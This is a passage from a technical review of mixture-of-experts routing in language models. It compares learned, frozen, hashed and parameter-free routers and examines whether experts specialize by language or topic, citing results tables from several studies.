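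Fixed assignment did worst overall, but it matched token routing on translation into English and fell behind only on translation from English. This result is evidence against one hand-made allocation rather than against labels in general.

A router that receives a label still learns. In its simplest form it is a table S with one row per target language and one column per expert, here 16 × 32 = 512 numbers, all random at the start. Every token of a French translation uses the French row, so the gradient for one entry adds up the evidence from all of them:

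$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial S_{\text{French},\,j}} = \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{French}} g_{j}\;\delta_t\cdot\bigl(E_j(h_t) - y_t\bigr) \qquad \text{for each chosen expert } j.$$

Each term is the score gradient from the section on prediction errors. If expert 7 works well for both French and Italian, both rows come to favor it, and nobody has to know beforehand that the languages are related. With fixed assignment, a designer decides which languages share experts before training starts, and prediction errors cannot correct that decision. The drawback of routing by language label is that a comma and a verb in the same sentence must go to the same experts.

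With 200 language pairs, 128 experts and 13 billion parameters, the advantage of labels mostly disappeared. Using labels in the decoder was slightly better for translation out of English, and token routing was slightly better for translation into English. The researchers suspect that keeping tasks apart in the decoder prevents useful sharing. Target-language labels also limit translation into English, because it all counts as one task and uses the same two experts in each layer. Labels still helped with serving, since a server needed only 200 million of the decoder's 6.5 billion parameters for a given task. Peak throughput was 2.6 times as high as with token routing.

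Later work gives the router more linguistic information. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse MoE with Language Guided Routing for Multilingual Machine Translation*, group the experts using representations of each language and run more experts for languages that are harder to translate. They report a BLEU gain of more than 5% over a dense model on a 100-language dataset, but that comparison doesn't isolate what the labels contribute.

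### Labels outside translation

Learned routing often performs worse than routing by task or domain label when the router makes one decision per example. In *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing*, Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel (2024) added experts to pretrained text and image models and fine-tuned them on data with a known task or domain. Routers trained with the usual approximate gradients, including top-k and REINFORCE, often did worse than sending each task to its own expert, although they could in principle have learned that assignment or a better one.

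The researchers attributed the learned routers' poor results to inexact gradients, and tested this by removing the discrete choice of expert. Their method averages the parameters of all the experts, weighted by the router's softmax values, and runs the resulting single expert once, so every step has an exact derivative. This router outperformed both routing by label and the routers trained with approximate gradients, so the inexact gradients had probably limited those routers.

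Averaging the experts adds little computation only when all the tokens in an example share one average. With 128 tokens and eight experts, a shared average adds about 3% to the computation in the experts. A separate average for every token would make that computation five times as large, which rules the method out for ordinary token routing.

Labels can also divide tasks more clearly among experts without improving predictions. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) compares training on prediction errors alone, training with a load-balancing loss, and training with a loss that ties each task to an expert. Only the task loss produced a clear match between tasks and experts, but accuracy was about the same in all three, and slightly higher with the task loss when there were more experts. Falke and colleagues built a reference router from language labels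 that did improve predictions, but it left about half the tokens unconstrained.

### Routers that never train

*Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices* (Fan, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) compares learned routers with routers that never learn. The models were small, with four experts in each of 12 layers and top-2 routing. Some routers learned as usual, some kept their random starting weights throughout ("frozen"), and others received new random weights at every training step. The table gives perplexity for token routing on Wikipedia text in four languages and on English web text.

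| Router | Wikipedia, four languages | English web text |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 9.907 | 22.632 |
| Frozen at random weights | 9.810 | 22.687 |
| New random weights at every step | 11.752 | 26.879 |
| Dense model, same computation | 10.831 | 24.387 |

The frozen routers performed about as well as the learned ones. The differences were 1% or less and came from single runs, so they mean little. Re-randomized routers did worse than a dense model, presumably because their experts never saw a consistent kind of token. When whole sequences were routed instead of tokens, the frozen routers again did at least as well as the learned ones, and the re-randomized routers did worst. On English text, however, all three did worse than the dense model.

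A frozen router can match a learned one because the rest of the model adapts to it. Gradients pass through the router's scores into the hidden state, as the section on prediction errors showed, whether or not the router's own rows can move. Compare how one gradient step of size η changes the score of expert i when it updates only the router's row, and when the row is frozen and the step moves only the hidden state:

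$$\text{row moves: } \Delta s_i = -\eta\,\lVert h\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}, \qquad \text{hidden state moves: } \Delta s_i = -\eta \sum_{j\in K} (w_i\cdot w_j)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}.$$

Random rows in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so w_i·w_j is close to zero unless i = j. The second expression is then approximately −η‖w_i‖² ∂L/∂s_i, which has the same form as the first. In the four-expert example, with perpendicular rows of length 1 and a step of 0.1, the scores of the two chosen experts move from 2.0 and 1.0 to 1.941 and 1.059, the same values as when the step updated the scores directly.

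A hidden state isn't a free parameter, so the token embeddings and earlier layers have to change to produce it. But with four experts, the router uses only four of the 768 directions in these models, which leaves the rest free for other information. Re-randomizing the router prevents this adaptation because the directions that the hidden states moved toward are replaced by the next step.

Routing by language didn't beat learned routing in these experiments either. When each sequence was routed once for all layers, perplexity was 11.716 with a hard-coded expert for each language and 11.605 with a learned router. However, the learned model ran two experts per sequence. If the language-routed model ran only one, as its description suggests, it is fairer to compare it with the learned one-expert version, which scored 13.632, and language routing did much better. The language-routed model and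 the two-expert learned model both did worse than a dense model with the computation of two experts (10.831), so a single decision for all layers was a poor design anyway.

The same study found that collapse did little harm under sequence routing, though it is sometimes used as evidence that collapse is harmless in general. Perplexity was 10.674 without a load-balancing loss, when a few experts dominated the early and late layers, and 10.667 with it. But extra experts didn't help under sequence routing. A layer with only two experts, both always on, scored 10.648, so a four-expert layer could collapse onto two without doing worse. With token routing, going from two experts to four lowered perplexity from 10.761 to 9.907, and collapse would presumably have lost most of that gain.

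### Routing by a lookup table

Frozen routers still respond to the hidden state, so they allow routing to be learned indirectly, which hash routing does not. In *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) assigned each vocabulary entry to an expert before training and kept the assignments fixed. Common words make some experts busier than others, so the version Roller and colleagues preferred assigns entries from most to least frequent, giving each to the expert with the lowest load so far.

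"Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models" compared a fixed table that assigns each token to an expert with the learned top-1 router of the Switch Transformer, using Reddit discussions. With one routed layer of 64 experts, perplexity was 23.16 for the table, 23.65 for the learned router and 24.90 for a dense model with the same computation. With 128 experts, the gap widened, with 22.89 for the table and 23.52 for the learned router. With 16 experts in each of five layers, the learned router had the lower perplexity, 23.00 against 23.21. In models with 4.5 billion parameters, the table also beat BASE layers, the balanced-assignment method, throughout training, and training ran about 11% faster.

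Different tables show what information a route needs. All of these use one layer of 64 experts.

| What decides the expert | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Current token, balanced table | 23.16 |
| Current token, random table | 23.22 |
| Current token, similar tokens together | 23.90 |
| Current token, similar tokens apart | 23.17 |
| Previous token | 24.16 |
| Position in the text | 25.07 |
| Next token, as predicted by a dense model | 25.02 |
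| The actual next token | 1.97 |

Sending similar tokens to the same expert did worse than assigning tokens to experts at random. Roller and colleagues suggest that telling similar tokens apart takes the most capacity, so similar tokens should go to different experts. If so, learned routers are at a disadvantage, because they tend to send similar hidden states to the same expert. Uneven load could also explain the result, since clusters of similar tokens can differ in size.

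Routing on the answer, as in the last row, leaks information about the answer to the model, so it is not a real routing method. A choice among 64 experts can carry up to 6 bits, and the dense model's perplexity of 24.90 corresponds to 4.6 bits of uncertainty per token. Routing on the answer removed 3.7 of those bits. This shows how strongly a route can affect a prediction, but the row above shows that routing on a guess at the answer does not give the same benefit.

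The learned router in this comparison was weak, so the result doesn't show that learned routing is pointless. As the section on prediction errors explained, its training signal only compares the chosen expert with doing nothing. It also depended heavily on its balancing loss, without which it scored 24.80, barely better than the dense model. When the researchers gave a trainable router the current token's identity instead of the hidden state, its score improved from 23.65 to 23.43, still worse than the fixed table. They took their results as a sign that the learned methods of the time weren't routing particularly well.

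*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) later found a clearer benefit from learning. It trained models of about 80 million parameters on Wikipedia text, with 1,024 tiny experts per layer, of which 12 ran for each token. An ordinary learned router reached a perplexity of 32.76. A learned router that compares tokens and experts by cosine in a 64-dimensional space reached 33.93, or 35.03 when its random starting directions were frozen. A fixed rule based on position reached 36.04. Both unlearned rules did worse than a dense model with the same computation, which reached 34.49, so they lost the whole benefit of having more experts. Each unlearned rule ran only once, but the gaps are several times larger than the variation between repeated runs of the learned cosine router.

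This seems to contradict the result with four experts. A possible reason, based on the derivation above, is that 1,024 random directions can't all be nearly perpendicular in 64 dimensions. Moving a token toward one frozen expert then also moves it toward many others, which makes it harder for the hidden states to adapt.

### Routers without parameters

Two studies from 2026 replace the router's matrix with something simpler that still depends on the hidden state. The running-average router of Ahrac and colleagues, adapted from the K-means clustering algorithm, scores each expert and updates its average c_i as follows:

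$$s_i = \frac{c_i\cdot h}{\lVert c_i\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert} + b_i, \qquad c_i \leftarrow 0.99\,c_i + 0.01\,\bar h_i,$$

where b_i is the expert bias and h̄_i is the average hidden state sent to expert i in the current micro-batch. An old average loses half its influence after 69 updates, a short time in a run of 21,000 steps. No gradient reaches the routing decision, so the router simply follows the tokens it has already sent.

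This router raised training perplexity by 2.6% compared with a learned one, mostly through errors on rare tokens. On held-out web text the increase was 3.0%. The extra loss per token was 0.044 in the tenth of tokens where the last expert chosen and the first one rejected had the closest scores, and 0.016 in the tenth where the gap was widest. Learning therefore seems to help most at the boundaries between experts. Ahrac and colleagues conclude that averaging captures a substantial part of what a router learns. Measuring that part would also require a frozen or random router in the same 1-billion-parameter model, to show how much a bad router raises perplexity.

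Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026), in *Self-Routing*, went further and read the scores directly from the hidden state. With eight experts, the last eight numbers of the hidden state are the router scores. This is the same as using a frozen router whose rows are perpendicular and have length 1, so the approximation in the derivation above becomes exact. The model learns to encode its routing choices in those eight numbers.

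They compared it with other routers in a 12-layer model with top-2 routing and no balancing loss. HellaSwag tests how well a model chooses the sensible ending to a passage, and higher scores are better.

| Router | HellaSwag accuracy (%) | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 38.5 | 26.7 |
| Read from the hidden state | 39.0 | 27.4 |
| Frozen random matrix | 38.9 | 27.0 |
| New random scores on every pass | 32.8 | 34.6 |
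| None (dense model) | 33.3 | 33.6 |

The learned router had a validation loss of 2.711 and self-routing had 2.712 over three runs of each with less training data, a difference well within the variation between runs. The two stayed close in a model with 2 billion parameters. Eight random positions worked as well as the last eight.

Self-routing also spread tokens more evenly. The busiest expert in a layer took 38% of them on average, against 45% for the learned router. But designers normally train learned routers with some form of balancing. When the researchers added a load-balancing loss to another model with eight experts, the learned router's validation loss fell from 2.842 to 2.821 and self-routing's fell from 2.838 to 2.833, which put the learned router ahead by about 1% in perplexity.

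### How much training the router adds

These experiments differ in size, data and design, but each lets readers compare a learned router with a rule that has no trained routing weights.

| Study | Experts per layer | Rule without a trained router | Perplexity relative to the learned router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roller and colleagues | 64, in one layer | Table of tokens | 2.1% lower |
| Roller and colleagues | 16, in five layers | Table of tokens | 0.9% higher |
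| Fan and colleagues, four languages | 4 | Frozen random matrix | 1.0% lower |
| Fan and colleagues, English | 4 | Frozen random matrix | 0.2% higher |
| Mohamud and colleagues, with balancing loss | 8 | Scores read from the hidden state | 1.1% higher |
| Ahrac and colleagues | 64 | Running averages | 2.6% higher |
| Ternovtsii and Bilak, cosine routers | 1,024 | Frozen random directions | 3.2% higher |

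Training the router's weights improved results by at most about 3% in these models, roughly as much as Qiu and colleagues gained by balancing over larger batches. Fan and colleagues got results 19% worse when they re-randomized the router. Most of the benefit of routing therefore comes from sending the same kind of token to the same experts throughout training, which a fixed random matrix can do.

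With a frozen matrix or self-routing, the division of labor isn't random, because the hidden states learn to fit the router and prediction errors still affect which tokens go where. Only the token table prevents the routing from being learned, and it fell behind when several layers had experts. A table ignores context, so it can't use what the earlier layers have computed.

The largest model in the comparison, from the 2021 test of a token table against BASE layers, had 4.5 billion parameters. None of these studies froze the router of a model that picks 8 of 128 experts at every layer. The two largest losses come from the studies with 64 or more experts and routing rules based on the hidden state, so the value of a trained router may well grow with the number of experts.

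### Whether the rejected experts were better

A learned router can beat a frozen one in training comparisons even if both are far from the best available choice. Yoon and colleagues tested how trained models' routing compares with the alternatives. They took correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to difficult mathematics problems, and changed the experts for one token at a time in the last layer. For each token, they drew 32 alternative sets of eight experts from the 32 experts the router scored highest, adding random noise to the scores so that higher-ranked experts were drawn more often. They then recorded the probability that the model assigned to the actual next token with each set.

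They classed tokens as confident if their average probability under the alternatives was above 90%, ambiguous if it was between 50% and 90%, and fragile if it was 50% or less.

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's set was the best of the 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability of the next token, router's set | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
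| Probability of the next token, best set | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

A set picked at random would be the best of 33 about 3% of the time, so on fragile tokens the router's set was the best less often than chance. The gap of 20 percentage points on these tokens was similar in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE, but 12 points in gpt-oss-20b.

The gap overstates how much a better router could gain, because the test picks the best set after seeing the answer. Suppose a sentence could continue equally well with "so" or "then". Each alternative set shifts the prediction slightly toward one word or the other, so when "so" comes next, the set that leaned furthest toward it looks best, even though no router could have predicted which word would follow. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may exaggerate the room for improvement when the actual token came up by chance. Picking in hindsight also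 helps explain a rate below chance, since the noisy sets vary more than the router's own and are more likely to give extreme predictions.

The comparison with the average alternative doesn't have this problem, and there the router's set gave the next token about the same probability as the average of the noisy sets, at every level of difficulty. On hard tokens, the router's ranking of its top experts seems to carry little information. The full ranking does carry some, since Teng and colleagues more than doubled a different model's loss by sending tokens to experts in the middle of it. The router can apparently separate plausible experts from implausible ones, but can't tell which of the plausible ones will do best. That fits the way it learns, because the gradient never compares the set that ran with a set that didn't.

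Yoon and colleagues compared the router's choices with alternative sets of experts on hard tokens from about 2,000 correct solutions. Where an alternative set lowered the loss, they raised the scores of the experts found only in that set and lowered the scores of those found only in the router's set. They changed only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the parameters. On competition mathematics, both updated models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b, became slightly more likely to solve a problem in at least one of several attempts.

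The update had mixed effects on the routes. On a fixed set of solutions, the router's chosen set of experts was the best on 1.9% of fragile tokens, up from 0.6%. But the average probability that set gave the next token fell from 37.5% to 35.0%, partly because the update changed which tokens counted as fragile. Yoon and colleagues present the update as proof that some errors on hard tokens are routing errors, not as a practical method. They suggest testing a few rejected expert sets during pretraining, which would give the router the information it lacks but would require running extra experts.

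## Whether routers separate languages

*ST-MoE* (2022) found no language experts in a model pretrained on many languages, even though languages seem like the easiest groups for a router to find, because a few words are usually enough to identify one. Among the encoder experts whose tokens the paper lists, one received numbers, another proper names, and another prepositions and conjunctions, including both "for" and the French "pour". English, French, Japanese and Chinese tokens went to the same experts.

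*ST-MoE* attributes this to load balancing. The researchers' software balanced the load within groups of 2 to 4 sequences, with each sequence in a single language, and the eight-language tests by Falke and colleagues also found that balancing within such small groups hinders separation. But the *ST-MoE* researchers had tried balancing across all groups, and the loads were usually less even and the model worse.

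They may also have looked at the wrong layers. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a paper on a translation system, averaged the router's outputs for each of 53 languages and compared the averages in four expert layers. In the decoder's last expert layer, languages went to different experts, and languages of the same family went to similar ones. The encoder's first expert layer showed some of this separation, while the encoder's last and the decoder's first routed all languages much alike. A study that looks only at the tokens sent to encoder experts would therefore miss the strongest separation.

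### Measuring routes on parallel text

A router may treat French and Thai texts differently because the texts cover different topics. Bandarkar and colleagues avoided this problem by using FLORES-200, which contains the same passages in many languages. They compared English with 12 other languages in four models: OLMoE, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Phi-3.5-MoE, which picks 2 of only 16 experts.

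For each passage and layer, they averaged the softmax values over all the tokens, which gives the share of routing that each expert attracts. Write a for the English shares, b for the shares in the other language, and m for the average of a and b. With H for entropy, their measure of routing divergence is

$$D(a,b) = \frac{H(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(a)+H(b)\right)}{\log N - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(H(a)+H(b)\right)}.$$

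The numerator is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The denominator corrects for routing growing more concentrated from layer to layer, which would otherwise dominate the comparison. The result is 0 when both languages use the experts in the same proportions, and it can't exceed 1.

Because of its denominator, the measure understates separation where routing is concentrated, as in late layers, and exaggerates small differences where routing is nearly even, as in early layers. Suppose a layer has 128 experts, and English spreads evenly over half of them while Thai spreads evenly over the other half. In bits, the numerator and the denominator are both 7 − 6 = 1, so the divergence is 1. If English instead uses a single expert and Thai a different one, the languages are just as separate, but the denominator is 7 and the divergence is only 0.14.

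### Apart at the ends, together in the middle

In Qwen3, divergence from English was high in the first layers, low in the middle and high again at the end for every language. The other models showed this U-shape less clearly. Phi-3.5-MoE sent all languages to the same few experts in its first layer, so its U-shape appears only when the first two layers are excluded. In OLMoE, whose training data were almost all English, most languages showed no U-shape, but French and Chinese did. Measuring divergence from Chinese or French instead of English gave similar curves.

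Other measures can show whether the shape depends on the formula. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the experts each language used most in each layer. To compare two languages, it divides the number of experts on both lists by the number on either, so identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. The table shows each language's overlap with English when Qwen3 worked on the same mathematics problems in each language.

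| Language | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Russian | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Japanese | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Thai | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Bengali | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Swahili | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The late separation appears in every row. The early separation is weaker, and Spanish and Japanese don't show it. In Phi-3.5-MoE, on a question-answering test, the average overlap was 0.23 in early layers, 0.22 in the middle and 0.05 in late ones, so only the late separation appeared.

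Sharing in the middle layers fits earlier findings that the middle layers of dense models represent the same meaning similarly across languages. The router then selects similar sets of experts for similar hidden states.

In the late layers, non-English tokens are also routed to a smaller set of experts. Bandarkar and colleagues drew 500 random pairs of tokens from each passage and counted the experts each pair shared. Non-English pairs shared more experts than English pairs, and far more in the last layers. The researchers attribute this to a balancing loss applied to mostly English data, which spreads English over many specialized experts and leaves few for other languages.

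### Routing like English and reading well

Belebele is a reading comprehension test built on FLORES passages, so the researchers could compare routing with comprehension. In the middle layers, languages routed more like English tended to score higher. The correlation between divergence from English routing and accuracy was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers and between −0.40 and −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b, with the other two models in between. Divergence therefore accounts for 64% to 90% of the variation in accuracy in OLMoE but 16% to 36% in gpt-oss-20b (the squared correlations). With only 12 languages, a correlation of −0.40 could easily be due to chance.

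A strong correlation doesn't show that different routes cause poor reading. A model that has hardly seen Bambara, a West African language, will produce odd hidden states for it, and those could explain both the odd routes and the wrong answers. So the researchers changed the routes directly. They found the experts that ran much more often on English mathematics than on general English text, then raised those experts' router scores in the middle layers while the model solved problems in other languages. The gentler version added half the standard deviation of all the token's scores to each chosen expert's score, and the stronger one set the chosen experts' scores to the maximum. They did the same with medical questions.

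| Model | Layers changed | Mathematics, before and after | Medicine, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8–35 of 48 | 76.4 → 78.0 | 68.2 → 69.1 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 8–17 of 32 | 57.5 → 58.9 | 57.8 → 58.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4–19 of 24 | 68.9 → 71.5 | 63.8 → 64.5 |

The scores are percentages averaged over 10 non-English languages for mathematics and 13 for medicine. Changing 2 to 23 experts per model raised these averages by about 1 to 2 points. Scores for individual languages changed much more, with Swahili rising from 52.4 to 62.0 in gpt-oss-20b and Thai falling from 84.8 to 80.4 in Qwen3.

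Most other changes lowered the scores, including random ones and boosting the same kind of expert in layers just outside the middle region. Switching experts off never helped. Multilingual experts are those that run much more often on some non-English language than on English. Switching off many of them in the middle layers did little harm, and neither did switching off many task experts in the early and late layers. Switching off task experts in the middle layers and multilingual experts in the early and late layers caused a large drop. Combining the successful change with a boost to multilingual experts in the first and last layers erased most of the gains.

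The gains may be fragile, since the researchers tuned the strength of the change and the choice of experts for each model. Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RA-MoE*, tried the method on three more models, including OLMoE. It raised the three models' average scores over 18 combinations of task and language by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points. They ran it as a baseline for their own method, so they may have tuned it less carefully.

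Their own method changes the routing through training. They collected problems that a model solved in English but not in the target language, then fine-tuned the model to use its English routes on those problems in the middle layers. This beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.4 points on average. In a test with one model, training it to use the English routes in every layer removed most or all of the gain. The Bengali score was 32.9 when only the middle layers were trained this way, 30.2 when all layers were, and 29.5 with ordinary fine-tuning.

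Copying routes from languages other than English can also help. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, copying routes from Chinese raised the score on Japanese mathematics from 50.0 to 51.7, and copying them from Spanish raised it to 51.2, compared with 53.1 for English. In the same model, the lists of middle-layer experts that Deng and colleagues tied to mathematics in English, Chinese and Spanish overlapped by 0.458, compared with 0.071 for random lists.

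### Experts that belong to one language

In *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) classified Qwen3's experts by how often each of ten languages used them. (They are a different team from the one that proved the 2022 clustering theorem.) For each expert, they divided each language's usage frequency by the total over all ten languages. If one language's share passed a threshold, they called the expert exclusive to that language, and otherwise shared.

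Exclusive experts were common in early and late layers and rare in the middle. English and Chinese, which dominate the training data, had the most. Well-resourced languages such as French and Japanese had few. Bengali and Swahili had more than these, though the model is worst at those two. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model handles French well by using the dominant languages' experts, but has to rely on Bengali's own experts for Bengali.

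Part of that contrast may come from the choice of languages. If French and Spanish each use an expert for 40% of their tokens and the other eight languages each use it for 2%, French's share is 0.40/0.96, or 42%. If Bengali uses an expert for 40% of its tokens and the other nine languages each use it for 2%, Bengali's share is 0.40/0.58, or 69%. With a threshold of 50%, only Bengali gets an exclusive expert, because the list contains a close relative of French and none of Bengali. Adding Assamese could reduce Bengali's count without any change in the model. The choice of languages can't explain the whole contrast, since Korean and Arabic also have no close relatives on the list.

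To test what these experts do, the researchers stopped the router from choosing each language's exclusive experts in the early, middle or late layers, then gave the model mathematics problems in that language. They also checked whether it answered in the right language. All numbers are percentages.

| Language | Correct, nothing blocked | Early blocked | Middle blocked | Late blocked | Right language, nothing blocked | Right language, late blocked |
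|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 84.0 | 72.4 | 97.6 | 24.8 |
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 48.0 | 20.4 | 90.8 | 85.6 |
| German | 88.8 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 12.4 |
| French | 86.4 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 3.6 |
| Chinese | 90.0 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 87.6 | 95.2 | 89.2 |
| English | 92.8 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

When the French experts in late layers were blocked, the model solved French problems slightly better than before but almost never answered in French. It failed in a similar way when asked only to repeat a passage in the same language. Blocking experts in early layers made the model misread the problems, and the harm was greatest in Swahili and Bengali. Blocking one language's experts had little effect on other languages.

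This is the strongest evidence that some experts are language experts, because it shows what goes wrong without them. The result for the middle layers is weaker evidence, because those layers have few exclusive experts. The test removed little there, so a small effect was likely whatever the layers' role.

Chen and colleagues also raised the router's scores for middle-layer experts that English or Chinese uses heavily. On a mathematics test, raising the English experts added 1.9 points on average over six languages, and raising the Chinese experts added 0.7. They suggest that languages benefit most from a related source language, since Japanese gained 0.8 points from Chinese and nothing from English. But every score on the test is a multiple of 0.8, which suggests a set of 125 problems, so the Japanese gain was probably a single problem. Swahili gained 7.2 points from English, or about nine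 problems, which is less likely to be chance.

### Teaching an English model more languages

All these models had finished training, so the studies couldn't show how the separation arose. In *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026) continued training OLMoE on 35 billion tokens, with equal numbers of documents in English, Arabic, Czech, Spanish, Finnish, Hindi and Russian. They expected the router to separate the languages more.

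Before the extra training, the router in effect sorted text into two groups, English and everything else. In the last layer, English used very different experts from the other languages, which shared a small set and used it in similar ways. The extra training made the model much better at the new languages, with perplexity on Finnish text, for example, falling from 17.82 to 5.01. The non-English languages spread over more experts, though still fewer than English used. But the differences between languages grew mainly in the final layers, while staying about the same in the middle layers and shrinking slightly in the first.

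The study therefore found a single rise toward the end rather than a U shape. It used the Jensen–Shannon divergence without the entropy correction, and that omission alone makes early differences look smaller. But OLMoE also lacked a U for most languages in the earlier study, even with the correction, so the choice of model probably explains some of the difference. Late separation is the only feature that appears in every study.

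The researchers then adapted the model to six more languages, each with a partner among the original seven, such as Marathi with Hindi. They trained only the experts in the last two layers that the partner language used distinctively. On a grammar test, the six languages averaged 78.7% correct, compared with 76.9% with no adaptation and 73.8% with the same number of random experts trained. Adding the five experts in each layer that all languages used most raised the average to 83.6%, so most of the improvement came from shared experts, even in the layers where languages separate most.

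### Why related languages share experts

Routers recover some language relationships without any labels. Bandarkar and colleagues found that Bengali and Assamese take much more similar routes than Bengali and French, even in the middle layers. Zheng and colleagues compared the lists of experts that each language uses most in Qwen3, taken over all layers. The lists for Spanish and French overlap by 0.741, compared with 0.243 for English and Chinese and 0.95 for two halves of the data in one language. The Spanish and French result is close to a router that mixes the two languages, which the theory allowed.

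Bengali and Assamese share an ancestor, a script and many words, and French differs from Bengali in all three respects. Other language pairs help to separate the effects of ancestry, script and vocabulary.

| Languages compared | Script and vocabulary | Family | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi and Marathi | Same script, about 90% of tokens in common | Same branch | Similar in the last layer |
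| English and Dutch | Same script, about 9% of tokens in common | Same branch | Different in the last layer |
| Chinese and Japanese | Some characters in common | Unrelated | Similar |
| Arabic in Arabic script and in Latin letters | Different script | Same language | Similar, even in the middle layers |
| English and Swahili | Same script | Unrelated | Less similar than English and Russian |

Khandelwal and colleagues ran the same Bible chapters in 14 languages through OLMoE's tokenizer and counted the tokens each pair of languages shared. Pairs that shared more tokens had more similar routes in the last layer, with a rank correlation of −0.56 between token overlap and routing divergence. The correlations with divergence were, in absolute value, 0.46 for geographic closeness, 0.36 for similarity of sounds, 0.30 for similarity of grammar and 0.11 for language family. Token overlap was the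 best predictor, but it left about two-thirds of the variation in rank unexplained.

There is a simple reason why vocabulary should matter. Suppose each token always goes to the same expert, whatever the context. If P_a(v) is how often language a uses token v, the load that language a puts on expert i is

$$q_a(i) = \sum_{v\ \text{sent to}\ i} P_a(v).$$

If a router chooses experts by token identity alone, the expert loads of two languages can't diverge more than their token frequencies do, because each expert's load is the sum of the frequencies of its tokens. Two languages that use the same tokens equally often must therefore use the same experts equally often. This holds even if tokens are assigned to experts at random, so similar routes for Hindi and Marathi don't prove that the router has learned anything about Indian languages. Real routers also respond to context, especially in later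 layers, so the limit applies to them only loosely. Measuring language overlap in a model with a frozen random router would show how much of the similarity comes from vocabulary alone.

Arabic takes similar routes through the middle layers whether it is written in Latin letters or in its usual script, which suggests that the model detects the same language in both. Shared vocabulary can't explain the similarity, since the two versions have few tokens in common.

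There is only weak evidence that language family affects routing on its own. Related languages form visible blocks in Chen and colleagues' comparisons, but one of their examples, Russian and Ukrainian, also shares the Cyrillic script. Their other example, Chinese and Japanese, suggests an effect of script, because the two languages are unrelated. The distance between English and Dutch, which are related, is little evidence against an effect of family, because English stood apart from many languages in OLMoE.

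Hindi and Urdu would make a better test, because their grammar and everyday vocabulary are very close but their scripts differ. Khandelwal and colleagues studied both languages but paired Urdu with Arabic, which shares its script but belongs to a different language family. Training Arabic's experts together with the shared ones raised Urdu's score on the grammar test from 83.3% to 93.3%, the second-largest gain of the six languages. Doing the same with Hindi's experts would show whether family or script matters more.

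**Amount of training data.** Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, yet its expert lists overlap with those of English less than the Russian, Chinese or Japanese lists do, in early, middle and late layers. Script can't explain this, but Swahili's small share of the training data can. Zheng and colleagues argue that languages with a lot of training data (high-resource) and those with little (low-resource) use almost entirely separate experts. Their own reference figures show less separation. In Qwen3, low-resource languages overlapped with high-resource ones by 0.181 on average and with one another by 0.297. English and Chinese, both high-resource, overlapped by only 0.243, so most of the distance between the two groups also exists between these two languages.

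They also fine-tuned Qwen3 on Bengali and removed 128 experts that they had selected for that language. The model's Bengali reading score fell from 54.2 to 1.0, while its English score didn't drop. They describe the losses in other languages as moderate, but Telugu fell from 60.4 to 7.8 and Korean from 47.8 to 12.5, so the experts were hardly specific to Bengali. Swahili fell only from 27.4 to 21.1, which suggests that they didn't serve low-resource languages in general either. The heaviest losses were in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, which again suggests that script matters. But in the same test on Phi-3.5-MoE, Swahili lost 70% of its score, so the pattern doesn't hold across models.

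Of these experiments, only the continued training of OLMoE changed the data and measured the effect on routing. More Finnish and Hindi text spread those languages over more experts, so the amount of data does affect how many experts a language gets. But English still kept its own routes after the model, first trained on about 5 trillion mostly English tokens, was trained on 35 billion more in seven languages.

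## Whether routers separate topics and tasks

Languages differ in vocabulary, so a router that responded only to individual words would still separate Thai from French. Topics are harder to separate because texts on different topics share most of their common words. A router can send "the" or "after" to different experts in a medical article and a football report only if the hidden state reflects the surrounding words.

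### Routing by word

In 2024, the evidence suggested that routers mostly responded to words. Xue and colleagues counted how tokens from different sources spread over the 32 experts in one layer of OpenMoE. Books, code, scientific papers and web pages used the experts in nearly the same proportions, although code went slightly more often to one expert and books to another. Four programming languages also hardly differed in which experts they used. The differences were larger for natural languages, though Japanese and Korean used the same expert most, and for conversations about mathematics.

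The router sent individual tokens to particular experts much more consistently. The fragment "ed" went to the same few experts whether it ended "preferred" or "led". One expert's most frequent tokens included "have", "has" and "had", and another's included "can", "will" and "would". For most code and mathematics, the router favored expert 21, whose most frequent tokens included the equals sign, "and" and the line break, all of which are common in both. An expert that seems to specialize in mathematics when researchers count tokens by topic may therefore specialize in tokens common in mathematics, such as the equals sign.

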